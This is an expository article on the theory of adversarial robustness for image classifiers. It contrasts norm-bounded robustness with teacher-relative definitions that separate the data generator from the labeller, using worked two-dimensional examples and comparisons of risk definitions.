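# Adversarial robustness defined relative to a teacher: separating what labels mean from where the data come from

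## Data source, teacher and student in a labelling problem

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. The usual definition sets a limit on the size of the alteration and requires the answer to stay correct under every alteration within that limit. A smaller body of theory, dating from 2016, defines robustness as agreement between the trained model and whoever gives the labels their meaning, usually a person. This definition also covers inputs that the source of the training data would never produce. The two definitions differ because the standard mathematics of learning does not separate the source of the inputs from what makes a label correct.

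### Supervised classification

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. To build one, programmers collect inputs, have people label them, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters of a model (here usually a neural network) until its outputs match the labels. The labelled examples form the training set. Robustness papers often use three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

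Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, set out the standard account. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the output of the classifier $f$ misses $y$; the simplest, the 0–1 loss, equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training makes the average loss on the training set small. A model can achieve that by memorising, however, so the account adds an assumption: one probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$ generates the training examples and all later ones, each independently of the rest. The quantity that matters is then the risk, the average loss on a fresh pair:

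$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Under the 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability of a mistake. Nobody knows $D$, so practitioners hold out some labelled examples as a test set and measure the fraction of mistakes on it. With a large test set, this fraction is a good estimate of the risk, but only for inputs of the kind that $D$ produces.

### Adversarial examples and the norm-bounded loss

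Image classifiers with excellent test results can fail on images that have been altered in ways a person doesn't notice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures and notes that a human sees no change.

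The pattern is not random. If $J(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss that the network with parameters $\theta$ incurs on the pair $(x, y)$, the added pattern is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The formula uses only the signs of these rates, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. In the panda picture $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the size of the effect with a linear model, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its $n$ pixel values. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so steps of 0.007 shift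 the score by roughly $1{,}050\,m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are linear enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

To turn such cases into a requirement on classifiers, most researchers change one thing in the risk. Before the classifier sees the input, an attacker may alter it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

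Here $(x, y)$ is again a pair from $D$, and $\delta$ is the alteration, a list of numbers to add to $x$, one for each pixel value. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures its size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice for images, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value; under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the straight-line distance between $x$ and $x + \delta$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, the largest size allowed. The maximum is the highest loss that an alteration within this budget can cause, and the expectation averages that loss over pairs from $D$. This expression is the norm-bounded adversarial loss, and a classifier for which it is small has norm-bounded robustness.

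Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) focused on minimising this loss over $\theta$ in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The inner maximisation attacks the network, the outer minimisation trains it to resist attack, and adversarial training alternates between them. They chose the set of allowed alterations to represent perceptual similarity, and said they left better notions of similarity to later work. The choice matters because "the norm and the radius are part of the robustness specification" (from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Learning theorists often allow a more general set of alterations around each input, as *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) does, but the structure of the definition stays the same.

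After more than a decade of work on this loss, classifiers have improved but still do worse than people. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration within budget. No one can try every alteration, so they run strong attacks and count the images still labelled correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four robust ImageNet classifiers. The best labelled 79.7% of unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

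### Labels for inputs that the distribution never produces

The weak point of the norm-bounded loss is that it marks the classifier's answer on $x + \delta$ against $y$, the label that the distribution $D$ supplied for $x$. Nobody labelled $x + \delta$ itself. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training replaces the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points." Copying is harmless as long as the correct label is the same at both points. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) objects that the correct label may differ between them, and that the loss should not penalise a classifier for following a real change of label.

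The joint distribution offers no replacement for the copied label. What it contributes about labels is the conditional probability of $y$ given $x$, and probability theory fixes that quantity only up to sets of inputs that have probability zero, as Petersen and Zech point out. Suppose that $D$ generates photographs of pandas and wombats. A photograph with a computed pattern on top is not a photograph, and $D$ gives such images no probability. One could decree that all of them show wombats, or that all of them show pandas, and $D$ would be exactly the same distribution either way. (Pixel values are discrete in practice, so "no probability" often means "so little that no feasible sample contains such an image". The consequence for learning is the same.)

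This uncovered region is most of the space. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the photographs in any one class vary along only about 20 dimensions. A trained network still gives an answer for every point in the space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli adjusted random noise until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 dimensions, and many still looked like noise to a person.

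This matters because an attacker can submit any array of pixels, not only inputs drawn from $D$. People can often label such inputs. For example, the altered panda lies outside the distribution of photographs, but anyone who looks at it will call it a panda. The added pattern on its own, however, shows neither animal.

Reznik and colleagues tested human labelling further from ordinary photography. They searched an image generator's input space for 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers gave conflicting labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time on average, and seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the results indicate that people share much of a labelling rule beyond natural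 images and that norm-bounded training recovers only part of it. They do not establish a definite label for every picture, because participants could not answer "neither". The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with participants at close to the chance rate, but that figure is largely a result of the design. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way choice, exactly one matches the participant, so their average agreement is 50% whatever people answer.

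The teacher need not be human. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) cites work in which attackers used an evolutionary search to produce variants of malicious PDF files that a learned detector classified as benign. No ordinary source of documents would generate those files, but each has a correct label, which a virtual machine can determine by opening the file and recording what it does.

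Enlarging $D$ to include the attacked inputs raises two difficulties. Attackers compute their inputs from the finished classifier, so nobody can write down the enlarged distribution before training. Somebody also has to label the added inputs, so the problem again needs a labeller specified separately from the joint distribution.

### Three parts and a record

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher* (Ma and Ying, 2020) divides a learning problem into three components. The data generator $\mu$ is a probability distribution over inputs alone, the teacher $T$ labels those inputs, and the student $S$ is the model trained on the labelled examples. It is also useful to track the recorded labels $L$, which are the labels that actually appear in the dataset.

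| Symbol | Name | What it is | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Data generator | Distribution of training and test inputs, without labels | Only those it can produce |
| $T$ | Teacher | The intended label of an input | All, though the answer may be "uncertain" |
| $L$ | Recorded labels | The labels written into the dataset | Only those in the dataset |
| $S$ | Student | The trained model's answer | All |

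The intended concept is the labelling rule that the teacher wants the student to learn, and $T$ denotes both this rule and the teacher. The uncertain set $U$ contains the inputs for which the teacher has no definite answer, such as the pattern that shows neither panda nor wombat. The teacher is usually a person or a group of people, but Ma and Ying also allow physical processes and other neural networks. In one of their examples, the teacher is a network that outputs the probability of class A. Its answer is A if the probability is above 0.99, B if it is below 0.01, and "uncertain" in between.

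Recorded labels can differ from intended ones because annotators make mistakes or the labelling instructions don't capture what was intended, and such cases need separate treatment. Unless stated otherwise, $L(x) = T(x)$ for every training input $x$. This assumption makes the student's task easier, and it isolates the problem that even perfect labels cover only inputs that $\mu$ has produced.

The usual account, which starts from a joint distribution $D$, can be restated in these terms. If $\mu$ is the distribution of $x$ under $D$ and the teacher $T$ is the conditional distribution of $y$ given $x$, then the pair $(\mu, T)$ reproduces $D$. However, $D$ determines $\mu$ but determines $T$ only where $\mu$ puts probability. If $\mu$ covered the whole space, the split would only be a change of notation.

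### The Bayes rule

No classifier has a lower risk on $D$ under the 0–1 loss than the Bayes rule. With two labels, 1 and −1, this rule outputs 1 where the conditional probability of 1 exceeds one half and −1 where it is below one half. The Bayes rule may therefore seem to determine the missing labels.

The lowest possible risk can be above zero. Suggala and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly over two squares in the plane. On the right-hand square, where the horizontal coordinate runs from 1 to 3, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. On the left-hand square, where it runs from −3 to −1, the label is −1 with probability 0.7. The Bayes rule predicts 1 on the right and −1 on the left, and it is wrong 30% of the time.

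The strip between the squares is two units wide and contains no data. A classifier that switches its answer at 0 and one that switches at 0.9 both have risk 0.3. Both are Bayes rules, because the definition constrains a classifier only on the support of the distribution (roughly, the region where data can occur). If an input at the edge of the right-hand square is moved from 1 to 0.8, the first classifier still answers 1 but the second answers −1, a difference that risk on $D$ does not measure.

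The ambiguity is worse when the data do not vary in some direction. Petersen and Zech construct such a case, and a two-dimensional version is enough to show the problem. Let every input from $\mu$ have the form $(t, 0)$, with $t$ between −1 and 1 but never 0, and let the teacher label any point in the plane by the sign of its first coordinate. Suppose a student answers with the sign of $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Since $x_2$ is always zero on the data, the student is a Bayes rule with no errors, and even unlimited data from $\mu$ would not reveal a difference between it and the teacher. But lowering the second coordinate of $(0.5, 0)$ by 0.06 changes the student's score from 0.05 to −0.004 and flips its answer, while the teacher's label stays the same.

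Formulas for the Bayes rule also fail away from the data. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) writes the probability of a class as the density of $x$ under that class divided by the sum of its densities under all classes. Where there are no data, every density is zero or undefined, so the quotient has no value. The paper therefore assumes a noisy version of the data that covers the whole space. This defines the rule everywhere, but the assumed noise then determines the labels away from the data, and a person might label those points differently.

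Petersen and Zech distinguish the Bayes rule from their "ground-truth classifier", which represents how a human would label the data. The ground-truth classifier has an extra output for irrelevant inputs, and it must be correct even outside the support of the data. They also show that the distinction doesn't matter when every input either lies in the support or is irrelevant, because a Bayes rule then has no adversarial examples. It can have them when some relevant inputs lie outside the support.

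### Oracle, base classifier, teacher

Definitions of an adversarial example came to treat the labeller separately in several steps. In 2016, Wang and colleagues argued that earlier definitions had overlooked the "oracle", the process that generates correct labels, and they compared how an oracle and a classifier measure the distance between two inputs. In 2018, Suggala and colleagues introduced a "base classifier", which for images is the human visual system, and stopped counting an alteration as adversarial if it changes the base classifier's answer. Ma and Ying introduced the term "teacher" in 2020, and the journal version of their paper, *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires an Active Teacher*, appeared in the *Journal of Computational Mathematics* in 2021. They name the oracle paper as their closest predecessor but drop its comparison of distances, which they consider helpful in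 proofs but hard to identify in practice. They instead compare the regions of input space in which the teacher and the student give each label.

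## Robustness defined relative to a teacher

Ma and Ying leave distance out of their basic definition because it can rank the similarity of pictures differently from human sight. They illustrate this with an optical illusion. One picture looks like a face, and a second, which differs from it in 15,037 pixel values, looks like two fish. A third is the face with noise added to 812,311 pixel values, and still looks like a face. The $\ell_2$ distance from the face is 43.0 to the fish and 89.2 to the noisy face. A norm bound large enough to include the noisy face also includes the fish, so robustness within that bound would require a classifier to label the fish "face".

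### The teacher's regions and the uncertain set

Suppose that there are two classes, A and B, and let $X$ be the set of all possible inputs. The teacher's answers divide $X$ into three regions:

$$\Omega_A=\{x: T(x)=A\},\qquad \Omega_B=\{x: T(x)=B\},\qquad U=\{x: T(x)=\text{uncertain}\}.$$

The first two regions together form the region of certainty, $C=\Omega_A\cup\Omega_B$. With more than two classes, $C$ is the union of all regions with a definite label. These regions do not depend on the data generator $\mu$.

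Ordinary classification rarely needs an uncertain set, because people who build datasets collect things they can label, so $\mu$ concentrates on $C$. But an attacker can submit any input. Without $U$, the teacher would have to name a class for every array of pixels, including static, and a robust student would have to reproduce those arbitrary choices along with the exact position of the teacher's boundary. *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does not use an uncertain set. Its teacher is a fixed neural network that labels every input, and its adversarial example is the input, within a small ball around a data point, at which the student's output differs most from the teacher's. This suits a network, which always has an output, but not a human teacher, who would have no label to give for static.

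With human teachers, someone must decide the boundary of $U$. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, showed each image to five workers, offered an "N/A" button for images that fitted no class, and took the majority vote as the label. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which judges label an image as a bird, a bicycle, or ambiguous. An attack would succeed only if the judges were unanimous. This rule makes $U$ larger than a majority vote would.

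One person's confidence would be a poor guide to the boundary. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, even when a participant marked an answer "certain", the majority of the other nine viewers predicted it only about 93% of the time. The choice of boundary affects whether the student counts as robust, because robustness becomes easier to achieve as $U$ grows, and every student is robust relative to a teacher who is never certain.

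### Strong and attack-relative robustness

Ma and Ying define an adversarial example as an input $x$ in $C$ with $S(x)\neq T(x)$. Song and colleagues had already defined an "unrestricted adversarial example" in almost the same way, as an image on which the classifier disagrees with an oracle that labels only images that look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) extended the oracle's domain to any input with a recognisable class, which is close to the region of certainty. Ma and Ying use their definition of an adversarial example to define a robust student in two ways.

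A student has strong adversarial robustness if it has no adversarial examples at all:

$$S(x)=T(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in C.$$

It follows that if a change to an input leaves the teacher's definite label the same, the student's answer also stays the same, however large the norm of the change. On $U$ the student may give any answer, so its boundary need not match the teacher's.

Attack-relative robustness restricts the inputs that count. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ takes $\mu$ and $S$ and returns a family $\mathcal{P}=\mathcal{A}(\mu,S)$ of input distributions. The student is robust to the attack with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

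$$\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\nu}\big(S(x)=T(x)\,\big|\,x\in C\big)>1-\varepsilon.$$

Here $\nu$ is a distribution that the attacker can produce. The conditional probability is the share of inputs outside $U$ on which student and teacher agree, and the infimum is the lowest such share over the whole family. In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerated error rate between 0 and 1, not the attacker's budget. The letter $r$ will stand for the size of an alteration.

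Ma and Ying give three examples of attacks. The norm-bounded attack produces every distribution whose support lies within $r$ of the support of $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{P}=\big\{\nu:\ \text{for every } x\in\mathrm{supp}(\nu)\text{ there is } x'\in\mathrm{supp}(\mu)\text{ with }\|x-x'\|_p\le r\big\}.$$

This resembles the usual definition but differs in two ways. First, the student's answer on an altered input is correct if it matches the teacher's label for that input, rather than the label of the original input. Second, alterations that land in $U$ do not count.

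The density-ratio attack changes only how often inputs occur:

$$\mathcal{P}=\Big\{\nu:\ c\le\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\le\frac1c\Big\},\qquad 0<c<1.$$

The ratio $d\nu/d\mu$ is how many times as likely an input is under $\nu$ as under $\mu$. With $c=1/2$, the attacker can at most double or halve the frequency of any kind of input. If all the data lie in $C$ and the student is wrong on 1% of them, its error under this attack is at most 2%. The attacker cannot introduce an input that $\mu$ never produces.

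The gradient-based attack yields a single distribution, which depends on the student:

$$\nu=\Gamma_{\#}\mu,\qquad \Gamma(x)=x+r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad g=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}.$$

To sample from $\nu$, one draws $x$ from $\mu$ and applies $\Gamma$, which moves $x$ a distance $r$ in the direction that increases the student's output fastest. Here $S$ must mean the student's numerical score, since a label has no useful gradient.

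### A student that is norm-robust and wrong

A two-dimensional example by Ma and Ying shows the difference between norm-bounded and strong robustness. Inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The teacher uses only $x_1$, labeling a point A if $x_1\ge 0.5$, B if $x_1\le -0.5$, and "uncertain" in between. The data generator is uniform on two opposite corner squares, one labeled A, where both coordinates lie between 0.5 and 1, and one labeled B, where both lie between −1 and −0.5. On these data, $x_2$ predicts the label as well as $x_1$ does.

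Suppose the student separates the classes with the straight line that stays as far as possible from both. The closest points of the two squares are the corners $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$. The line is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, $x_1+x_2=0$, and the student answers A where the sum is positive and B where it is negative. The sum is at least 1 on the A square and at most −1 on the B square, so the student makes no error on the data. A point's distance from the line is $|x_1+x_2|/\sqrt2$, which is at least 0.707 for every data point. Therefore, no alteration of a data point with $\ell_2$ size 0.7 or less changes the student's answer, and 0.7 is large in a square with sides of length 2.

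The region of certainty consists of two vertical strips, each 0.5 wide and 2 high, with a total area of 2. On the right-hand strip the teacher answers A, and the student wrongly answers B wherever $x_2<-x_1$. These points form a triangle of area

$$\int_{0.5}^{1}(1-x_1)\,dx_1=0.125.$$

The left-hand strip contains a matching triangle at the top, so the student is wrong on an area of 0.25 out of 2, or 12.5% of the region of certainty. At $(0.6,-0.9)$, for example, the teacher's label is A, but the sum is −0.3, so the student's label is B.

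The same student also shows how norm-bounded robustness differs from robustness to the norm-bounded attack. About 15% of the data lie within 0.9 of the line, so the norm-bounded 0–1 loss with a budget of 0.9 is about 15%. All of these errors fall in the uncertain strip, because the nearest inputs on which the student contradicts a definite label are one unit away from the data. The student therefore passes the attack-relative test for every $r$ below 1. The gradient-based attack doesn't find the student's errors at any step size, because it moves points parallel to the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. This keeps the difference between their coordinates at 0.5 or less, while in the two triangles that difference is at least 1.

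Song and colleagues found a comparable gap in a real classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of MNIST test images, no alteration within a budget of 0.1 could cause an error. They trained a generator to draw new digits, rather than altering existing images, and searched its output for digits that the classifier mislabelled. Workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of these images. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the neighbourhoods of given images.

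The robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested are a second case. Four classifiers were used to make the pictures, and the design held their agreement with the viewers to chance only on average, so a single one could have done much better. In a simulation, a classifier that shared the viewers' rule reached about 86% agreement. None of the four came near that. Even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled alike, their agreement ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. Among the seventeen other classifiers, accuracy under norm-bounded attack had no significant correlation with agreement with the viewers. However, all seventeen came from the top of a robustness leaderboard, which limits what a correlation could reveal.

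### A student that is right and not norm-robust

The implication also fails in the other direction. In a second example by Ma and Ying, class A fills the upper-left quadrant of the plane, class B fills the lower-right quadrant, and the teacher is uncertain elsewhere. The two regions touch at the origin, so there is no margin between them. A student that separates them with the line $x_1=x_2$ agrees with the teacher on all of $C$, since the line runs entirely through $U$, and the student has strong robustness.

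The point $(-t,t)$ belongs to A, the point $(t,-t)$ belongs to B, and the distance between them is $2\sqrt2\,t$. For any budget $r>0$, this distance is below $r$ when $t$ is small enough, so an alteration within the budget changes the student's answer. The change is correct because the teacher's label changes too. Therefore, no classifier that labels both quadrants correctly can keep its answer constant within $r$ of every input. Ma and Ying consider such abrupt boundaries common, for example when a person decides whether a number is positive or which of two objects is larger.

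The example concerns the worst input, whereas the norm-bounded loss is an average over $\mu$ and can be small here. If the data are uniform on the two quadrants, with coordinates at most 1 in absolute value, the share of data within $r$ of the line is $r^2$ for small $r$, so the student's loss is 1% with a budget of 0.1. The example proves that strong robustness doesn't imply norm-bounded robustness, but how much the difference matters in an application depends on how much of the data lies near such a boundary.

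### The missing condition of nearness

Strong robustness means zero error wherever the teacher is sure. An adversarial example is usually an input close to one that the classifier gets right, but the strong definition does not require this closeness. For example, if a classifier trained on photographs labels every line drawing of a panda "gibbon", each drawing is an adversarial example under this definition because people recognise it as a panda. This is so even though nobody altered the drawings and no small change turns a photograph into a drawing. Most researchers would call this an ordinary failure to generalise. The standard is also very hard to meet, since a student that misclassifies even one such drawing is not strongly robust, and for images no feasible amount of testing can establish strong robustness.

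Ma and Ying suggest that wherever adversarial examples exist, some will be perceptually close to a correctly classified data point. This is true in their first example because the teacher ignores $x_2$. The misclassified point $(0.6,-0.9)$ has the same first coordinate as the data point $(0.6,0.9)$, so this teacher cannot distinguish them, although they are 1.8 units apart. Ma and Ying offer no general proof, and the line drawings are a counterexample. Their suggestion also depends on what the teacher perceives, but the function $T$ gives only labels.

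Others doubt that nearness matters much for security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count as an adversarial example any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match may want to get past an automated copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit, from changes that no person could detect to any input at all.

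The attack-relative definition can accommodate both positions because the attack is a parameter. Undetectable changes correspond to one family $\mathcal{P}$, cropped videos to another, and strong robustness to the family of all distributions on $X$. Researchers who consider nearness essential can write it into the attack, with or without a norm. *SCOOTER* (2025), for instance, defines unrestricted adversarial examples relative to a reference image and requires the change to be imperceptible, without using a norm to limit it. This flexibility is a good answer to the objection, provided that the formula for the attack expresses what its author intends.

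### Why the tolerance has no effect

The norm-bounded attack, as Ma and Ying write it, does not meet that condition. Their family $\mathcal{P}$ limits the support of $\nu$ but not how much probability $\nu$ can put on any part of it. It therefore includes point masses, distributions that produce the same input $z$ every time, and as a result $\varepsilon$ has no effect on whether the student passes. If some $z$ lies within $r$ of the data, the teacher is certain about it, and the student gets it wrong, then student and teacher agree with probability 0 under the point mass on $z$, so the student fails for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If there is no such $z$, they agree with probability 1 under every $\nu$ that gives $C$ any probability, so the student passes for every $\varepsilon$.

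In the two-dimensional example, the lowest agreement between teacher and student is 1 when $r<1$. At $r=1$, the attacker can move the data point $(-0.5,-0.6)$ to $(0.5,-0.6)$, which is exactly one unit away. The teacher labels the new point A and the student labels it B, so the lowest agreement falls to 0.

For the same reason, the weights of $\mu$ don't affect robustness. A kind of input that $\mu$ produces once in a billion draws counts as much as all the others together. Even with $r=0$, the attacker can choose any one data input, so a single definite error on the data is enough for failure. Every ImageNet classifier in the study by Reznik and colleagues would fail on unaltered photographs, as long as people are sure about at least one of those it mislabels. If $\mu$ includes Gaussian sensor noise, which gives every region of the space some probability, the support of $\mu$ is the whole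 space, so robustness to the norm-bounded attack is the same as strong robustness at every radius.

To repair this, one can limit how far the probability in $\mu$ may move. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, analyse such a limit with the ∞-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$. The condition $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le r$ holds when one can turn $\mu$ into $\nu$ by moving its probability about so that none of it travels farther than $r$. A point mass on $z$ then meets the limit only if practically all the data lie within $r$ of $z$. They prove that, for any non-negative function $\phi$ that satisfies a mild technical condition,

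$$\sup_{W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[\phi(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\phi(x')\Big].$$

The left side is the highest average of $\phi$ that the attacker can reach by moving the distribution. The right side is the average over $\mu$ of the highest $\phi$ that the attacker can reach by altering each data input separately, so it again depends on the weights.

This limit alone does not repair the attack-relative formula, because conditioning on $C$ leaves a loophole. An attacker could move a small part of the data onto the student's errors and the rest into $U$. The conditional probability ignores everything in $U$, so the measured agreement would again be 0. The loophole closes if the definition instead bounds the joint probability that an input lies in $C$ and the student gets it wrong. Let $\phi$ equal 1 on such inputs and 0 elsewhere. By the theorem,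 the requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\text{some } x'\in C \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le r \text{ has } S(x')\ne T(x')\big)<\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the probability that a new input from the data has an adversarial example within distance $r$. For the two-dimensional student, this probability is 0 when $r$ is below 1 and about 28% when $r=1.1$, so at $r=1.1$ the student counts as robust with a tolerance of 0.3 but not with 0.1. Apart from the uncertain set, this definition of robustness is the same as the error-region definition, which compares the student's answer with the true label of the altered input.

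*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) penalizes the movement of inputs, with weight $\lambda$, instead of capping it. When $\lambda$ is large, altered inputs stay close to the training samples, and the adversarial risk approaches the ordinary average loss on those samples.

### The student's answers on the uncertain set

Conditioning on $C$ causes a further problem when an attack puts every input in $U$. Suppose a gradient-based attacker uses $r=1.4$ against the two-dimensional student, pushing each class towards the line. (The formula moves both classes up the student's score, so the direction for class A must be reversed.) Each coordinate changes by about 0.99. The first coordinates of the A inputs, which ran from 0.5 to 1, now run from −0.49 to 0.01, and the B inputs are their mirror image, so every input is in the uncertain strip. The student changes its answer on more than 99%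 of the data, but $\mathbb{P}(x\in C)$ is 0 and the conditional probability is undefined. Under the joint probability the student passes, because none of the new answers contradicts a definite label.

Whether such a student should pass depends on what its answers on $U$ can cause. Gilmer and colleagues describe experiments in which voice-controlled devices obeyed sounds that human listeners could not understand. If the teacher is a listener and the labels are the possible commands, these sounds belong to $U$, and a device that unlocks a door in response has made no error under the definition. Adding the label "no command" makes the response an error, because a listener who hears only noise can be certain that it is not a request to unlock the door. The uncertain set $U$ contains both inputs that could belong to either class and inputs that clearly belong to neither, and the list of labels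 determines how many of the second kind it contains.

Brown and colleagues would let the model decline to answer as well. In their contest, only a confident wrong answer on an unambiguous image counts as a mistake. Entrants' models must also correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary images, which excludes models that always decline. This standard is more lenient than strong robustness, which requires the right label on all of $C$. It constrains answers on $U$ no more than strong robustness does, so a model can still label static "bird" with full confidence.

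A student's answers on $U$ and on $C$ are logically independent, but in trained networks they seem to be connected. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers by the dimension of the set of images, largely noise, that each one confidently assigns to a class. Networks with lower-dimensional sets were more accurate under norm-bounded attack. Even for the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class on the same measure. Their explanation is that if the images a network labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, some of them lie close to any photograph of a dog. The evidence is a correlation supported by a simplified model in which these sets are ellipsoids, so it does not establish that teaching a network to decline on noise would correct its errors on recognisable images. It suggests that a network's confidence on inputs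 outside $C$, which both of Ma and Ying's definitions leave out, carries information about its errors inside $C$.

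## Other definitions of an adversarial example and when they agree

Most definitions of an adversarial example involve an original input $x$ drawn from $\mu$ and an altered version $x'$ close to it. The definitions differ in whether they compare the student's answer on $x'$ with the student's own answer on $x$, the teacher's label for $x$, or the teacher's label for $x'$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by this choice and found that researchers were using all three without always noticing.

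### Three comparisons

Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if the student labels $x'$ differently from $x$. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if the student's answer on $x'$ differs from the true label of $x$. Under the error-region definition, the answer must differ from the true label of $x'$ itself. Let $d$ be a distance between inputs and $r$ the attacker's budget. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a successful alteration within budget:

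$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r&=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le r \text{ has } S(x')\ne S(x)\big),\\
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r&=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le r \text{ has } S(x')\ne T(x)\big),\\
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_r&=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le r \text{ has } S(x')\ne T(x')\big).
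\end{aligned}$$

With a budget of zero, the first risk is zero and the other two equal the ordinary error rate. Diochnos and colleagues also define robustness for each version as the average distance from a random input to the nearest successful alteration.

The norm-bounded loss belongs to the second kind. Under the 0–1 loss it equals the corrupted-instance risk, which is still the default in practice. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, calls $x'$ adversarial if the classifier's answer on it differs from $y$, the ground-truth label of $x$. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular label other than $y$. If the alteration turns the input into a genuine member of the target class, the attack succeeds by this standard even though the classifier's answer is correct.

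The learning theory paper *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) calls the error-region definition "exact-in-the-ball" and the corrupted-instance definition "constant-in-the-ball", where the ball is the set of all inputs within $r$ of $x$. Exact-in-the-ball requires the student to match the teacher everywhere in the ball, while constant-in-the-ball requires it to give the true label of $x$ throughout. If the teacher's label changes inside the ball, no student can meet both requirements.

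### Initial correctness and an unchanged true label

The three definitions coincide under two assumptions. The first is initial correctness, $S(x)=T(x)$ for the original inputs. The second, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", is that the true label stays the same nearby, $T(x')=T(x)$ for every $x'$ within budget. Truth proximity is the strictest form of the margin condition. If both assumptions hold, $S(x)$, $T(x)$ and $T(x')$ are the same label, so the definition can use any of them.

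Each assumption closes one gap. Initial correctness makes prediction change equal to corrupted instance, and the margin condition makes corrupted instance equal to error region. The formulas also show how much a partial failure can cost. On an input that the student already gets wrong, a corrupted-instance attack succeeds without any alteration, so

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r\le \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r\le \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r+\text{ordinary error}.$$

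The corrupted-instance and error-region risks differ by at most the share of inputs that lie within $r$ of a point with a different true label. Either risk can be larger.

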